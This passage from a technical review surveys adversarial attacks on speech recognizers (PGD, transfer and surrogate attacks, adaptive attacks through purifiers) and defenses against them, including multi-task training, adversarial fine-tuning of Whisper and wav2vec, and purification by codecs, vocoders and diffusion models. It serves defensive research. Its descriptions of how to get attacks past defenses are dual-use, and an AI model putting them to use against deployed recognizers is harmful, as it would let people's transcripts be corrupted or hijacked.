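where a and c set the weight of each task. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 260,000 recordings from Common Voice and attacked about 1,000 test recordings. The attack was targeted PGD with an L2 limit of 2.0, or about 20 dB on the reference utterance. The table gives target WERs, so higher is better for the defender. The combined models use equal weights for CTC and attention, and the one with all three tasks sets a to 0.7.

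| Training tasks | Output used for transcription | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.5% | 15.2% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Attention | Attention | 93.4% | 72.3% | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| CTC, attention | Both | 61.6% | 37.5% | 26.1% | 20.4% |
| CTC, attention | Attention | 100.0% | 81.3% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| CTC, attention, accent | Attention | 100.7% | 85.1% | 73.7% | 67.0% |

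Das and Chau report that the multi-task model in the bottom row gains 17.25 points over the single-task attention model and 59.90 over the single-task CTC model after 2,000 steps. More than two thirds of the larger gain comes from using an attention decoder instead of CTC, so 17 points is the better estimate of what multi-task training adds. Adding the accent task to a model already trained with both CTC and attention contributed only about 4 of those points.

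Training with CTC helped, but the main pitfall the researchers identify is using the CTC output for transcription, which made the combined model much easier to attack than the attention model alone. They suspect that CTC's very confident predictions let the attacker overrule the decoder. The accent task also needed a suitable weight. With a set to 0.9 and no CTC training, the target WER after 2,000 steps was 47.3%, slightly worse than without the accent task.

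Attention-based models may have a smaller advantage when the attacker's target text is realistic. Das and Chau used lorem ipsum, a Latin-like filler text, which is probably harder to make a model output than ordinary English. Shah and colleagues found the opposite ranking with untargeted attacks. CTC models were the most robust, although many of them also had self-supervised encoders.

Das and Chau's attacker had full access to the model and attacked the same combination of outputs that produced the transcript. Since the defense has no separate component to hide, this was a fair white-box test, and it was adaptive in that limited sense. But Das and Chau did not design an attack around the weaknesses of multi-task training. Such an attack could, for example, use the discarded CTC layer, which is still attached to the shared encoder, to help steer the encoder towards the target sentence. The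 target WER was also still falling after 2,000 steps, so a longer attack would probably have done better.

### What the attacker has to pay

These training methods mostly force an attacker to use louder noise. With full noise augmentation, the successful perturbations had 1.4 to 1.5 times the amplitude on the two attention models, 1.2 times on the Transformer and almost the same amplitude on wav2vec 2.0. The increase matters if someone is listening and the attack was already almost too loud for them to ignore, but on the Transformer the noise was still faint.

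Extra iterations hinder attackers less. The largest increase from full augmentation was from 107 iterations to 186, which matters little when the attacker prepares the audio in advance. Das and Chau's attention model reached a target WER of 67% after about 1,200 steps, estimated by interpolation, so the attacker needed about 1.7 times as many steps against their best multi-task model. The extra steps could matter for attacks on live speech, where time is short.

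These methods have little effect on accuracy on clean speech. Multi-task training improved it slightly, with WER falling from 16.6% for the attention model to 15.9% for one that also learned accents. Full noise augmentation changed clean WER by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Neither study adversarially trained the same recognizers for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the benefit of adversarial training these methods provide, or whether they would add to it.

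## Adversarial fine-tuning of large pretrained recognizers

Organizations that need a recognizer for one language or industry usually fine-tune a public model such as Whisper on their own transcribed speech instead of training one from scratch, then run the result as a service without publishing its parameters. An attacker cannot compute gradients on the private model but can compute them on the public one. The developer can also use the public model's gradients to generate the attacks the private model is most likely to face, and train the private model against them.

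### Attacks that survive fine-tuning

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium, Whisper Large v3 Turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model and MMS-1B on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice. They computed untargeted perturbations on the public versions, using 50 steps of PGD at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and fed the altered audio to the fine-tuned versions. Average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and for Whisper medium in Polish from 9.6% to 86.7%. The public model reached 118.1%, so the attack remained largely effective after fine-tuning. WER under attack was still about 82% after fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish.

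Whisper's errors may be hard for users to notice because the false text can be fluent. In one example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Nafez and colleagues describe Whisper's failures as mostly inserted words, either repeated phrases or invented sentences, although the train example has no insertions, since the false transcript is shorter than the true one. The CTC models tended to break words into misspelled fragments, which are easier to notice.

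Nafez and colleagues chose untargeted attacks because an attacker may only want to escape automatic moderation, keyword search or audit logs. They did not test targeted attacks, which can also transfer between models fine-tuned from the same public encoder. Olivier and colleagues tested this with three wav2vec 2.0 models that differed only in the amount of transcribed speech used for fine-tuning. Targeted perturbations computed on one model had a character-level success rate of 43% to 81% on the other two, far above the score for unrelated sentences.

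### Training on attacks against the public model

Let L_b be the loss of the public model and L_t the loss of the private model, whose parameters are θ. Standard adversarial fine-tuning starts from the public model and searches at each update for the perturbation that most raises L_t. Nafez and colleagues' first change is to search on the public model, which stays frozen:

δ_b = the δ within the limit that maximizes L_b(x + δ, y)

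minimize over θ: average of L_t(x + δ_b, y)

The private model still learns to output the correct transcript, but the perturbations no longer depend on its parameters. They are the ones an attacker with access only to the public model would compute. During training, the search for perturbations takes ten steps at 22 dB, which allows noise with 1.8 times the amplitude allowed in the 27 dB test. Nafez and colleagues chose the larger limit to make up for the small number of steps.

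In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) had already used this idea for image classifiers. They trained on attacks against three or four public models and tested with 264 combinations of public model and attack method. On ImageNet, their classifier was 63% accurate under the most successful combination, compared with 36% for the best conventionally adversarially trained model of the same design. The PubDef classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 78.6%, less than two percentage points below that of an undefended model. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, though, a white-box attack reduced such a classifier's accuracy to zero.

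### Why a narrower target may be easier to defend

Nafez and colleagues explain the advantage with the same linear approximation that links adversarial training to small natural noise. In it, standard adversarial fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary loss plus

ε · Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient of the private model's loss with respect to sample i. Training on attacks against the public model replaces this term with

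ε · Σ gᵢ · sign(bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the public model's gradient. To shrink the first sum, training has to make the loss less sensitive to every sample. The second sum only measures the effect of moving all the samples together in one particular direction.

Suppose a recording has three samples and the public model's gradient is (2, −1, 3), with signs +, −, +. At the start of fine-tuning, the private model is identical and has the same gradient. The sum of its absolute values and the sum of its entries multiplied by the public model's signs are therefore both 6. Later the private model's gradient might become (3, 4, 1). The sum using the public model's signs is then 3 − 4 + 1 = 0, so to this approximation the public model's perturbation no longer does any harm. The sum of absolute values has risen to 8, so an attacker with the private model's gradients could do more damage than before.

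The second sum can never exceed the first, so a model that made the first small enough would resist both kinds of attack. The argument is therefore about how hard each objective is to achieve in practice. When Nafez and colleagues doubled standard adversarial fine-tuning from four to eight passes through the data, the Polish Whisper model's WER under attack fell only from 44.0% to 41.5%, compared with 22.4% after four passes of training on attacks against the public model.

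Real perturbations may also be too large for the linear approximation. If the loss were linear, the first PGD step would find the best direction and the remaining steps would only repeat it. Nafez and colleagues cite earlier work in which first-order terms accounted for much of the vulnerability to perturbations of realistic size. They argue that the 27 dB limit keeps the noise in that range, but they don't measure how closely the approximation fits their recognizers.

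The second sum can also become negative, which would mean the perturbation helps the private model. This would be a form of label leaking. Because the public model never changes, the noise might contain especially consistent clues to the transcript. The Polish model's WER was still twice as high under attack as on clean speech (22.4% against 11.0%), so any such clues were far from enough to cancel the attack's effect. Testing with perturbations built from the public model's own transcripts would show whether the clues helped at all.

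### Keeping the encoder's output stable

The second part of the method is a penalty on the output of the encoder. Nafez and colleagues noticed that recordings with more character errors under attack also tended to have encoder outputs that had moved further from their clean values. They therefore add

(1/d) · ‖ h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x) ‖²

where h_t(x + δ) is the private encoder's output for the attacked audio, h_b(x) is the public encoder's output for the clean audio, and d is the number of values in each. They call this latent Jacobian regularization, because for small perturbations the movement of the output is approximately the encoder's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) times δ.

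The reference comes from the frozen model partly to rule out a useless solution. If both outputs came from the model in training, that model could reduce the distance to zero by giving the same output for every recording. With a frozen reference, the penalty also opposes both the attack's effect and the drift caused by fine-tuning. For example, if one encoder value is 1.0 in the public model, 1.3 in the private model on clean audio, and 1.8 in the private model under attack, the penalty pulls the last value towards 1.0 instead of 1.3.

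This hardly made fine-tuning less effective. In the full method, adding the penalty lowered the clean WER of Polish Whisper medium from 12.8% to 12.0% and raised that of wav2vec 2.0 from 16.4% to 16.8%. Whisper's WER under attack was 28.4% without the penalty, 24.2% with the public model as reference, and 26.6% with the private model's own clean output as reference, which was held fixed during each update to prevent the collapse.

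### Mixing the gradients of two models

Training against the public model gives limited protection against an adaptive attacker who trains a surrogate by the same procedure. Nafez and colleagues therefore also train on perturbations that should harm both the public and the private model.

These perturbations combine the two models' gradients, g_b and g_t, at each of the ten PGD steps. The attack uses momentum, a running total m that carries over most of the previous direction:

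mⱼ₊₁ = 0.9 · mⱼ + (1 − wⱼ) · g_b / ‖g_b‖₁ + wⱼ · g_t / ‖g_t‖₁

with wⱼ = 0.5 · (j + 1) / 10

Every sample then moves by a quarter of the limit in the direction given by the sign of m. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one model from dominating only because its gradients are larger. The private model's weight rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The attack therefore begins with the public model's weaknesses and moves towards those that remain after fine-tuning.

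The order of the schedule seems to matter little against surrogate attacks. Polish Whisper medium had a WER of 44.1% under a surrogate attack when trained with this schedule, 44.8% with the reverse schedule, and 49.0% with constant equal weights. It is unclear why both changing schedules did better than the constant one, and each result comes from a single training run.

The complete method, TransferBreaker, minimizes

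L_t(x, y) + 4 · L_t(x + δ, y) + 2.5 · (1/d) · ‖ h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x) ‖²

For each update, δ comes from either the public model alone or the mixed gradients, with equal probability. Using both for every update lowered WER under attack by only 0.4 points and nearly doubled training time.

### Results against the public model's perturbations

Averaged over four models and three languages, WER under attacks computed on the public model was 42.8% with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 27.8% with the full method. On clean speech, the public models averaged 24.5% before any fine-tuning, 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.3% after standard adversarial fine-tuning, and 18.9% after the full method. Standard adversarial fine-tuning therefore lost nearly half of the clean-speech improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and the full method lost nearly a third.

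The table gives word error rates for Polish Whisper medium. A dash marks a combination for which Nafez and colleagues give no figure.

| Training | Clean | Attack on public model | Attack on surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Public-model attacks | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
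| Public-model attacks, encoder penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% | – |
| Public-model attacks, mixed gradients | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% | – |
| Full method | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

Against an attacker who uses only the public model, training on that model's perturbations with the encoder penalty worked better than the full method. Adding the mixed gradients increased errors both under attack and on clean speech, but reduced the damage from surrogates by about 12 points. A developer who considers surrogate attacks unlikely has good reason to leave the mixed gradients out.

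The method also worked with very little data. With about 2.5 hours of Finnish speech, expanded fourfold by ordinary augmentation, it reduced Whisper medium's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% but raised clean WER from 15.8% to 17.6%.

Stronger attacks on the public model would change these figures only slightly. Nafez and colleagues tried seven alternatives to their usual attack. For Polish Whisper medium, the most damaging one randomly shifted, stretched or filtered the audio at each step, raising WER from 24.2% to 26.0%. For Portuguese, the usual attack was one of the weakest, with a WER of 21.7%, compared with 25.3% for plain PGD with 1,000 steps. They report each attack separately, so an attacker who picked the best one for each recording would do somewhat better.

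These attacks all start from the public model that the developer fine-tuned. An attacker could also try other public recognizers, which Nafez and colleagues do not test. In the image experiments, how a public model had been trained mattered more than its architecture. Sitawarin and colleagues found that leaving one kind of model out of training, such as models trained to withstand image corruption, could lower accuracy under the strongest attack by about 30 points. A recognizer trained against only one public model may likewise be vulnerable to attacks made with others.

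### When the attacker copies the defense

Sitawarin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot train their own models, but warn that a well-funded attacker probably could and might get past the defense. Training a speech model costs little. Nafez and colleagues' full training procedure took about 21 hours on one consumer GPU for 30 hours of Polish speech, and their surrogate used public audiobook recordings.

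The next table shows how the fully defended Polish Whisper model's WER rises with what the attacker has.

| What the attacker has | WER |
|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% |
| The training procedure and other Polish speech | 44.1% |
| The same, attacking six training checkpoints at once | 46.4% |
| The training procedure and the developer's own data | 48.6% |
| The private model's parameters | 57.5% |

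Most of the increase comes from knowing the procedure. Also having the developer's data added only 4.5 points, so keeping the recordings secret does little to stop such an attack. Even when the surrogate differed from the private model only in its random seed, the attack was about nine points less successful than a white-box attack. Nafez and colleagues infer that training runs differ enough to give each model some weaknesses of its own.

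An attacker could respond by training several surrogates with different seeds and looking for noise that works on all of them. This might be more effective than using the six checkpoints, which came from one training run and probably shared many of its peculiarities. Nafez and colleagues did not try this approach.

Against surrogates, the full method is hardly better than standard adversarial fine-tuning. Over six combinations of model and language, WER averaged 43.1% with the full method and 45.0% with the standard one. Both did much better than training on public-model attacks alone, which averaged 56.7%. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars because repeated training would have taken too much compute, and a difference of two points could easily come from the random seed. Under attacks on the public model, WER was 27.8% with the full method and 42.8% with the standard one. That gap is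 far less likely to be due to chance, since the full method did better in all 12 combinations.

The argument about narrow targets explains only part of the white-box results. Training on public-model attacks alone left the model 7 to 9 points more exposed to white-box attacks than standard adversarial fine-tuning did, which the narrow target explains well. The full method was within 0.6 points of standard adversarial fine-tuning in all four combinations tested, so it did not gain its advantage by leaving the model more exposed to white-box attacks. It seems to combine narrow protection with general protection.

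Unlike its counterpart for images, even the simpler method did not fail completely. With it, Polish Whisper medium had a WER of 65.8% under white-box attack, lower than the ordinarily fine-tuned model's 86.7% under a transfer attack. This may be because the private recognizer starts as a copy of the public one and changes only slightly in four passes, so perturbations computed on the public model remain close to the private model's worst case. The image classifiers did not start as copies of the models used to attack them.

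### Training time

For Polish Whisper medium, one pass through the 30 hours of speech took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 5.20 hours with the full method. The standard method took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, although a ten-step attack should make it take at least 11 times as long if each step takes as long as a training update. The steps were probably faster because they don't update the model's parameters. The full method is slower because the mixed perturbations need gradients from two models at every step. Memory use rose from 17.2 to 21.7 gigabytes, which still fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer card.

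At the same speed, one pass of the full method over 1,000 hours of speech would take about a week on one such GPU. Standard adversarial training on all 680,000 hours of Whisper's original training data would take about 66,000 GPU-hours per pass, which a large AI developer could afford but most organizations that fine-tune public models could not.

Perturbations against a frozen model can be computed once and reused in every training pass. Sitawarin and colleagues generated theirs before training and estimated that 50 passes then took about half as long as conventional adversarial training. This should also work for a recognizer trained only on public-model attacks, unless the developer varies the audio from pass to pass. It doesn't work for the mixed gradients, because they depend on the current private model.

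### Ordinary noise and added denoisers

Adversarial fine-tuning also made these large recognizers less sensitive to some ordinary distortions. Nafez and colleagues tested their Polish models on speech with background chatter at 15 dB and on speech compressed with a mobile-phone codec.

| Model and training | Clean | Chatter | Phone codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
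| Whisper medium, full method | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0, full method | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| MMS-1B, full method | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

Adversarial fine-tuning did not help Whisper with background chatter, which its varied training data had already prepared it for, but it improved all three models on phone-quality audio. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on noisy or compressed speech, which would be the obvious choice for a call center and would probably lose less accuracy on clean recordings than an adversarially fine-tuned model.

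Adding a denoiser to an ordinarily fine-tuned model was much less effective against attacks. With Polish Whisper medium, a standard speech denoiser left WER under attack at 64.2%. A diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, gave 51.8% but raised clean WER to 23.1%. These attacks did not account for the denoisers, so an adaptive attacker might do more damage.

### Other large speech models

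Standard adversarial training appears much more effective in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, but the paper's results also show that plain PGD can make a defense against transfer attacks look considerably stronger than it is. PGD perturbations computed on the public Whisper small model raised that model's WER to 61.1%, but raised the WER of an adversarially trained version only from 5.7% to 8.7%. A different attack, also computed on the public model but designed to transfer better, raised the trained version's WER to 30.3%.

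Developers could also make the public encoder robust before anyone fine-tunes it. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, did this for wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a similar encoder, WavLM. They tested them on classification tasks, such as spotting keywords and identifying speakers, and not on transcription. Their training needs no transcripts or labels. For each recording, the program looks for the perturbation that most changes the encoder's layers, measured by

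D = (1/β) · log( average over layers of exp(β · d_ℓ) )

where d_ℓ is the squared change in layer ℓ, scaled by that layer's usual size, and β is 30. Training then reduces D, which stays close to the value for the worst layer. With two layers that change by 0.1 and 0.5, D is 0.48, whereas their average is 0.3. A second term keeps the clean outputs close to those of the original encoder, much like the public-model reference in TransferBreaker.

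The encoder then stays frozen, and each task adds only a weighting of the encoder's layers and a simple classifier. Under white-box attacks at 30 dB, the wav2vec 2.0 encoder's accuracy at keyword spotting rose from 5.5% to 62.2%. Stabilizing only the last layer gave 38.2%. Across 12 combinations of encoder and task, accuracy under attack rose by 46.4 points on average, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1. The test is stricter than most, because a recording counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks.

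The second term was essential. Without it, attacks moved the layers even less, but accuracy was 30 points lower under attack and 19 points lower on clean input, because training had also removed information the classifiers needed. This supports Nafez and colleagues' choice of a frozen reference. Stabilizing every layer may matter less for transcription, since a recognizer normally uses only the encoder's last layer, while these classifiers combine all the layers.

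Training the shared encoder took 18.9 GPU-hours, plus 0.37 hours per task for a final adjustment of the classifier. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so the shared encoder takes less total time for two or more tasks. Full training was more robust. With it, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 63.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.4% with the shared encoder.

It is uncertain whether such an encoder would protect a transcript. The classifiers average the encoder's output over the whole recording, so a disturbance in a few frames may have little effect on their result, but it could change several words of a transcript. Mousavi and colleagues mention one recent method for speech recognition, by Wang, Wu and Liu, which adversarially fine-tunes a large speech model for that single task.

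## Cleaning the audio before recognition

Input purification means processing a recording before recognition to remove any adversarial perturbation. If f is the recognizer and g the processing step, the system outputs f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The premise is that a rough change to the audio may ruin the perturbation but leave the words intact. People understand speech over a bad telephone line, and recognizers usually cope with mild compression, but an attacker has tuned the perturbation to one exact input. Developers can add this step to a finished recognizer without retraining it or knowing which attack to expect.

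### Compression, filtering and quantization

The simplest purifiers are ordinary audio tools. MP3 compression discards sounds that louder ones mask, and a low-pass filter removes high frequencies that matter little for speech. Quantization rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of some number q. If q is 256 in 16-bit audio, a sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024. If an attacker raises that sample to 1,060, it still rounds to 1,024, so the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a sample from 1,140 to 1,200, the rounded value goes from 1,024 to 1,280, and a change of 60 becomes one of 256. Quantization therefore erases most small changes and enlarges a few, in a pattern the attacker did not plan.

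*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) cites earlier experiments with quantization and low-pass filtering. Quantization restored the correct label for 63.8% of attacked single-word commands. Low-pass filtering undid about 90% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on DeepSpeech, but noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary speech.

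MP3 compression seems to help against adversarial noise but not ordinary noise. In *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise*, Andronic (2020) attacked a full recognizer with CTC and attention outputs, using untargeted FGSM. Compressing the attacked recordings lowered the error rate, but compressing recordings with ordinary noise raised it. The attack took only one step and did not account for the compression.

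### Detecting an attack and recovering the words

A purifier can also serve as an alarm. The system transcribes the recording with and without processing, and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, measure the difference by the character error rate between the transcripts. They tested five kinds of processing on 100 Common Voice recordings, with full transcription by DeepSpeech or Lingvo:

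- lowering the sampling rate to 6,000 Hz and raising it again
- quantization to 6 bits
- filtering out very low and high frequencies
- reducing the audio to a mel spectrogram and rebuilding a waveform from it
- linear predictive coding (LPC), which keeps only a model of the speaker's vocal tract and regenerates the sound from random noise

When attackers were unaware of the defense, all five methods distinguished targeted attacks from clean recordings with 95% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 83% to 92% for universal perturbations that only caused errors, which were harder to detect because they garble the sentence instead of replacing it.

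A defense can detect an attack without recovering the original words. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, the attack made DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com", and most of the transformations restored nearly the whole original sentence. In another, the attacker designed the noise to survive room echoes and make Lingvo output a command to cancel a medical appointment. After mel reconstruction, Lingvo output "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment", which matches neither the command nor the original words. The system could reject that recording and ask the user to repeat the sentence.

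False alarms also matter more than the usual accuracy figures suggest. Rajaratnam and colleagues tested detectors on ten single-word commands, with equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings. Their best single method, the speech codec Speex, caught 88.5% of attacks, and 93.7% of its alarms were correct, so it must also have flagged about 6% of clean commands. If only one command in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 70 would be correct. When they flagged a recording only if at least two of six methods detected an attack, they caught 91.2% of attacks with about the same share of false alarms.

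### Resynthesizing speech with a vocoder

A neural vocoder purifies the audio more thoroughly. The system converts the recording to a mel spectrogram, discards the original waveform, and has the vocoder generate a new one from the spectrogram. Because the vocoder was trained on real speech, its output should resemble clean speech even when the spectrogram contains traces of an attack.

Żelasko and colleagues trained a Parallel WaveGAN vocoder on 100,000 LibriSpeech utterances and placed it in front of DeepSpeech 2 and the Espresso Transformer. They also tried Gaussian noise, either at a level of 0.01 during recognition or at random levels up to 0.3 during training. They call this randomized smoothing, though the system doesn't combine several noisy transcripts. The table gives results on 100 utterances under a targeted attack with masked noise. The attacker did not have the vocoder's gradients,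 except in the last row.

| Defense | DeepSpeech 2, clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER | Transformer, clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Noise during recognition | 20.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% | 11.9% | 103.0% | 24.7% |
| Noise in training | 13.2% | 97.2% | 82.6% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 12.6% |
| Noise in both | 14.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
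| Vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Vocoder, noise in training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |
| Vocoder, noise in both | 20.2% | 39.2% | 101.6% | 6.6% | 18.3% | 102.3% |
| Vocoder, noise and vocoder audio in training | 11.3% | 42.3% | 102.0% | – | – | – |
| Vocoder, noise in training, attacker has vocoder gradients | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% | – | – | – |

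Adding noise alone never recovered the spoken words, but it kept most of the attacker's sentence out of DeepSpeech 2's transcripts. It did not do so for the Transformer. But the attacks were not equally strong. The limit on the attacker's change to each sample started at 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and at 0.75 for the Transformer, which permits a perturbation far louder than speech.

The vocoder recovered much more. With noise-augmented training, the Transformer's WER under attack was only 15.8%, and its clean WER rose by less than one percentage point. The vocoder's own distortions affected DeepSpeech 2 more, but training it on resynthesized speech brought its clean WER back to 11.3%.

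When the attacker could differentiate through the vocoder, DeepSpeech 2's ground-truth WER rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, almost as high as with no defense. Even seven steps of PGD at a limit of 0.01 raised it to 76.7%, compared with 32.1% when the attacker ignored the vocoder. Target WER stayed at 93%, and Żelasko and colleagues conclude that the vocoder is a useful countermeasure. But their targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2 ran for at most 125 iterations, whereas Qin and colleagues used 5,000 in the original version of the attack. A longer attack might have made the model output the target sentence. Żelasko and colleagues did not run this test on the Transformer because it required too much computation, so the Transformer's 15.8% result applies only to an attacker unaware of the vocoder.

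They also found that label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less probability to each correct token, can make a recognizer look robust to weak attacks. At the 0.01 limit, the Transformer's WER under PGD-7 was 22.6% with label smoothing and 58.6% without it. Label smoothing made almost no difference against the longer targeted attack.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic audio in many small steps. To purify a recording, the system adds a little noise and runs the last few of those steps:

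noisy audio = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and ā falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps grows. The added noise should mask the perturbation, and the model then reconstructs plausible speech.

DiffWave, the diffusion model in both studies below, has 200 steps. After two steps, ā is 0.9997 and the noise level is 0.017. For the reference utterance, this gives an SNR of about 9 dB, so the model may remove some of the speech along with the noise.

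Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this on full sentences. They attacked DeepSpeech on 900 Common Voice recordings with the Carlini and Wagner method, without accounting for the purifier. Two steps reduced the attack's success rate from between 71% and 94%, depending on sentence length, to zero. Kühne and colleagues call this a complete defense, but the transcripts remained poor. For the longest sentences, character accuracy (100% minus the character error rate) changed as follows:

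| Diffusion steps | Clean recordings | Attacked recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 24.7% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 44.9% |

Used as a detector, the same purifier caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings.

### Two ways to attack through a purifier

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient of the loss through both stages. By the chain rule, this is

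∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u)), with u = g(x)

where J_g is the purifier's Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives. For a vocoder or a filter, the attacker can compute this exactly. For quantization the Jacobian is useless, because a sample of 1,000 still rounds to 1,024 after a tiny change, so the gradient is zero.

The attacker usually runs the real purifier in the forward pass but replaces J_g with the identity matrix in the backward pass. For example, if raising a purified value above 1,024 would increase the recognizer's loss, the attacker raises the original sample. After enough steps, the sample passes 1,152 and the purifier rounds it to 1,280. The approximation works well when the purifier's output stays close to its input. If the purifier is random, the attacker also averages gradients over several runs, as in attacks designed to work in many rooms. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification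 with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses both techniques because differentiating through its diffusion model takes too much computation.

Hussain and colleagues' adaptive attacker looked for noise that produced the target sentence both with and without processing, so that the transcripts would agree:

minimize over δ: c · ‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t) + L(g(x + δ), t)

The identity approximation was enough to defeat quantization and filtering. It failed on mel reconstruction and LPC, which change the waveform much more, so the researchers wrote differentiable versions of both. The table shows the largest change to any sample, averaged over recordings. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked recording gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

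| Processing | Largest change | Target produced after processing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | – | – |
| Filtering | 0.0028 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantization | 0.0066 | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 0.010 | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel reconstruction | 0.015 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel reconstruction | 0.031 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel reconstruction | 0.075 | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 0.015 | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 0.031 | 0% | 0.77 |
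| LPC | 0.066 | 73% | 0.21 |

Attacks needed hardly any extra noise to get past the filter. They beat Mel reconstruction and LPC only with noise that, on the reference utterance, could be louder than the speech. This is one of the better results for purification against adaptive attacks, but all the attacks were targeted. An attacker who only wants errors could look for noise that makes the transcripts of the original and cleaned audio wrong in the same way.

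### Diffusion models and codecs under adaptive attack

The main adaptive test of a diffusion purifier for speech used spoken digits rather than sentences. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) put DiffWave in front of a digit classifier and called the system AudioPure. The attacker used 100 steps of PGD through the purifier, with an L∞ limit of 0.002 or an L2 limit of 0.253. The adversarially trained classifier was trained on PGD-10 examples at the same L∞ limit. The table's last column is for FAKEBOB, an attack that only queries the system.

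| Defense | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | L2 attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure's advantage over adversarial training may be smaller than it looks, and the 84% is best treated as an upper estimate. Wu and colleagues attacked AudioPure using gradients computed by the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. *ADBM* (2024), a study of image purifiers, notes that later researchers found this method flawed for attacking such purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) beat earlier adaptive attacks on them by a large margin, partly by also disrupting the intermediate steps. AudioPure uses only three steps by default, so an attacker could probably store them all and compute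 the exact gradient.

Neural codecs are a clearer example of a defense that looks good because the attack on it is weak. A codec's encoder converts audio into vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A second codebook approximates the difference between the vector and that entry, a third approximates what is left after that, and so on. A decoder turns the chosen entries back into sound.

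Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three codecs on full LibriSpeech transcription with untargeted 100-step attacks. The table gives WERs for the base Whisper model, which had a clean WER of 5.3% without a codec. With no processing, the attack is ordinary PGD in both columns.

| Processing | Attacker ignores it, limit 0.001 | Identity approximation, limit 0.005 |
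|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 76.8% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% |

For all three neural codecs, the adaptive attack did less damage than the attack that did not account for the codec, even though the adaptive attack could use five times as much noise. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so these low error rates suggest that the adaptive attack missed damaging noise that existed.

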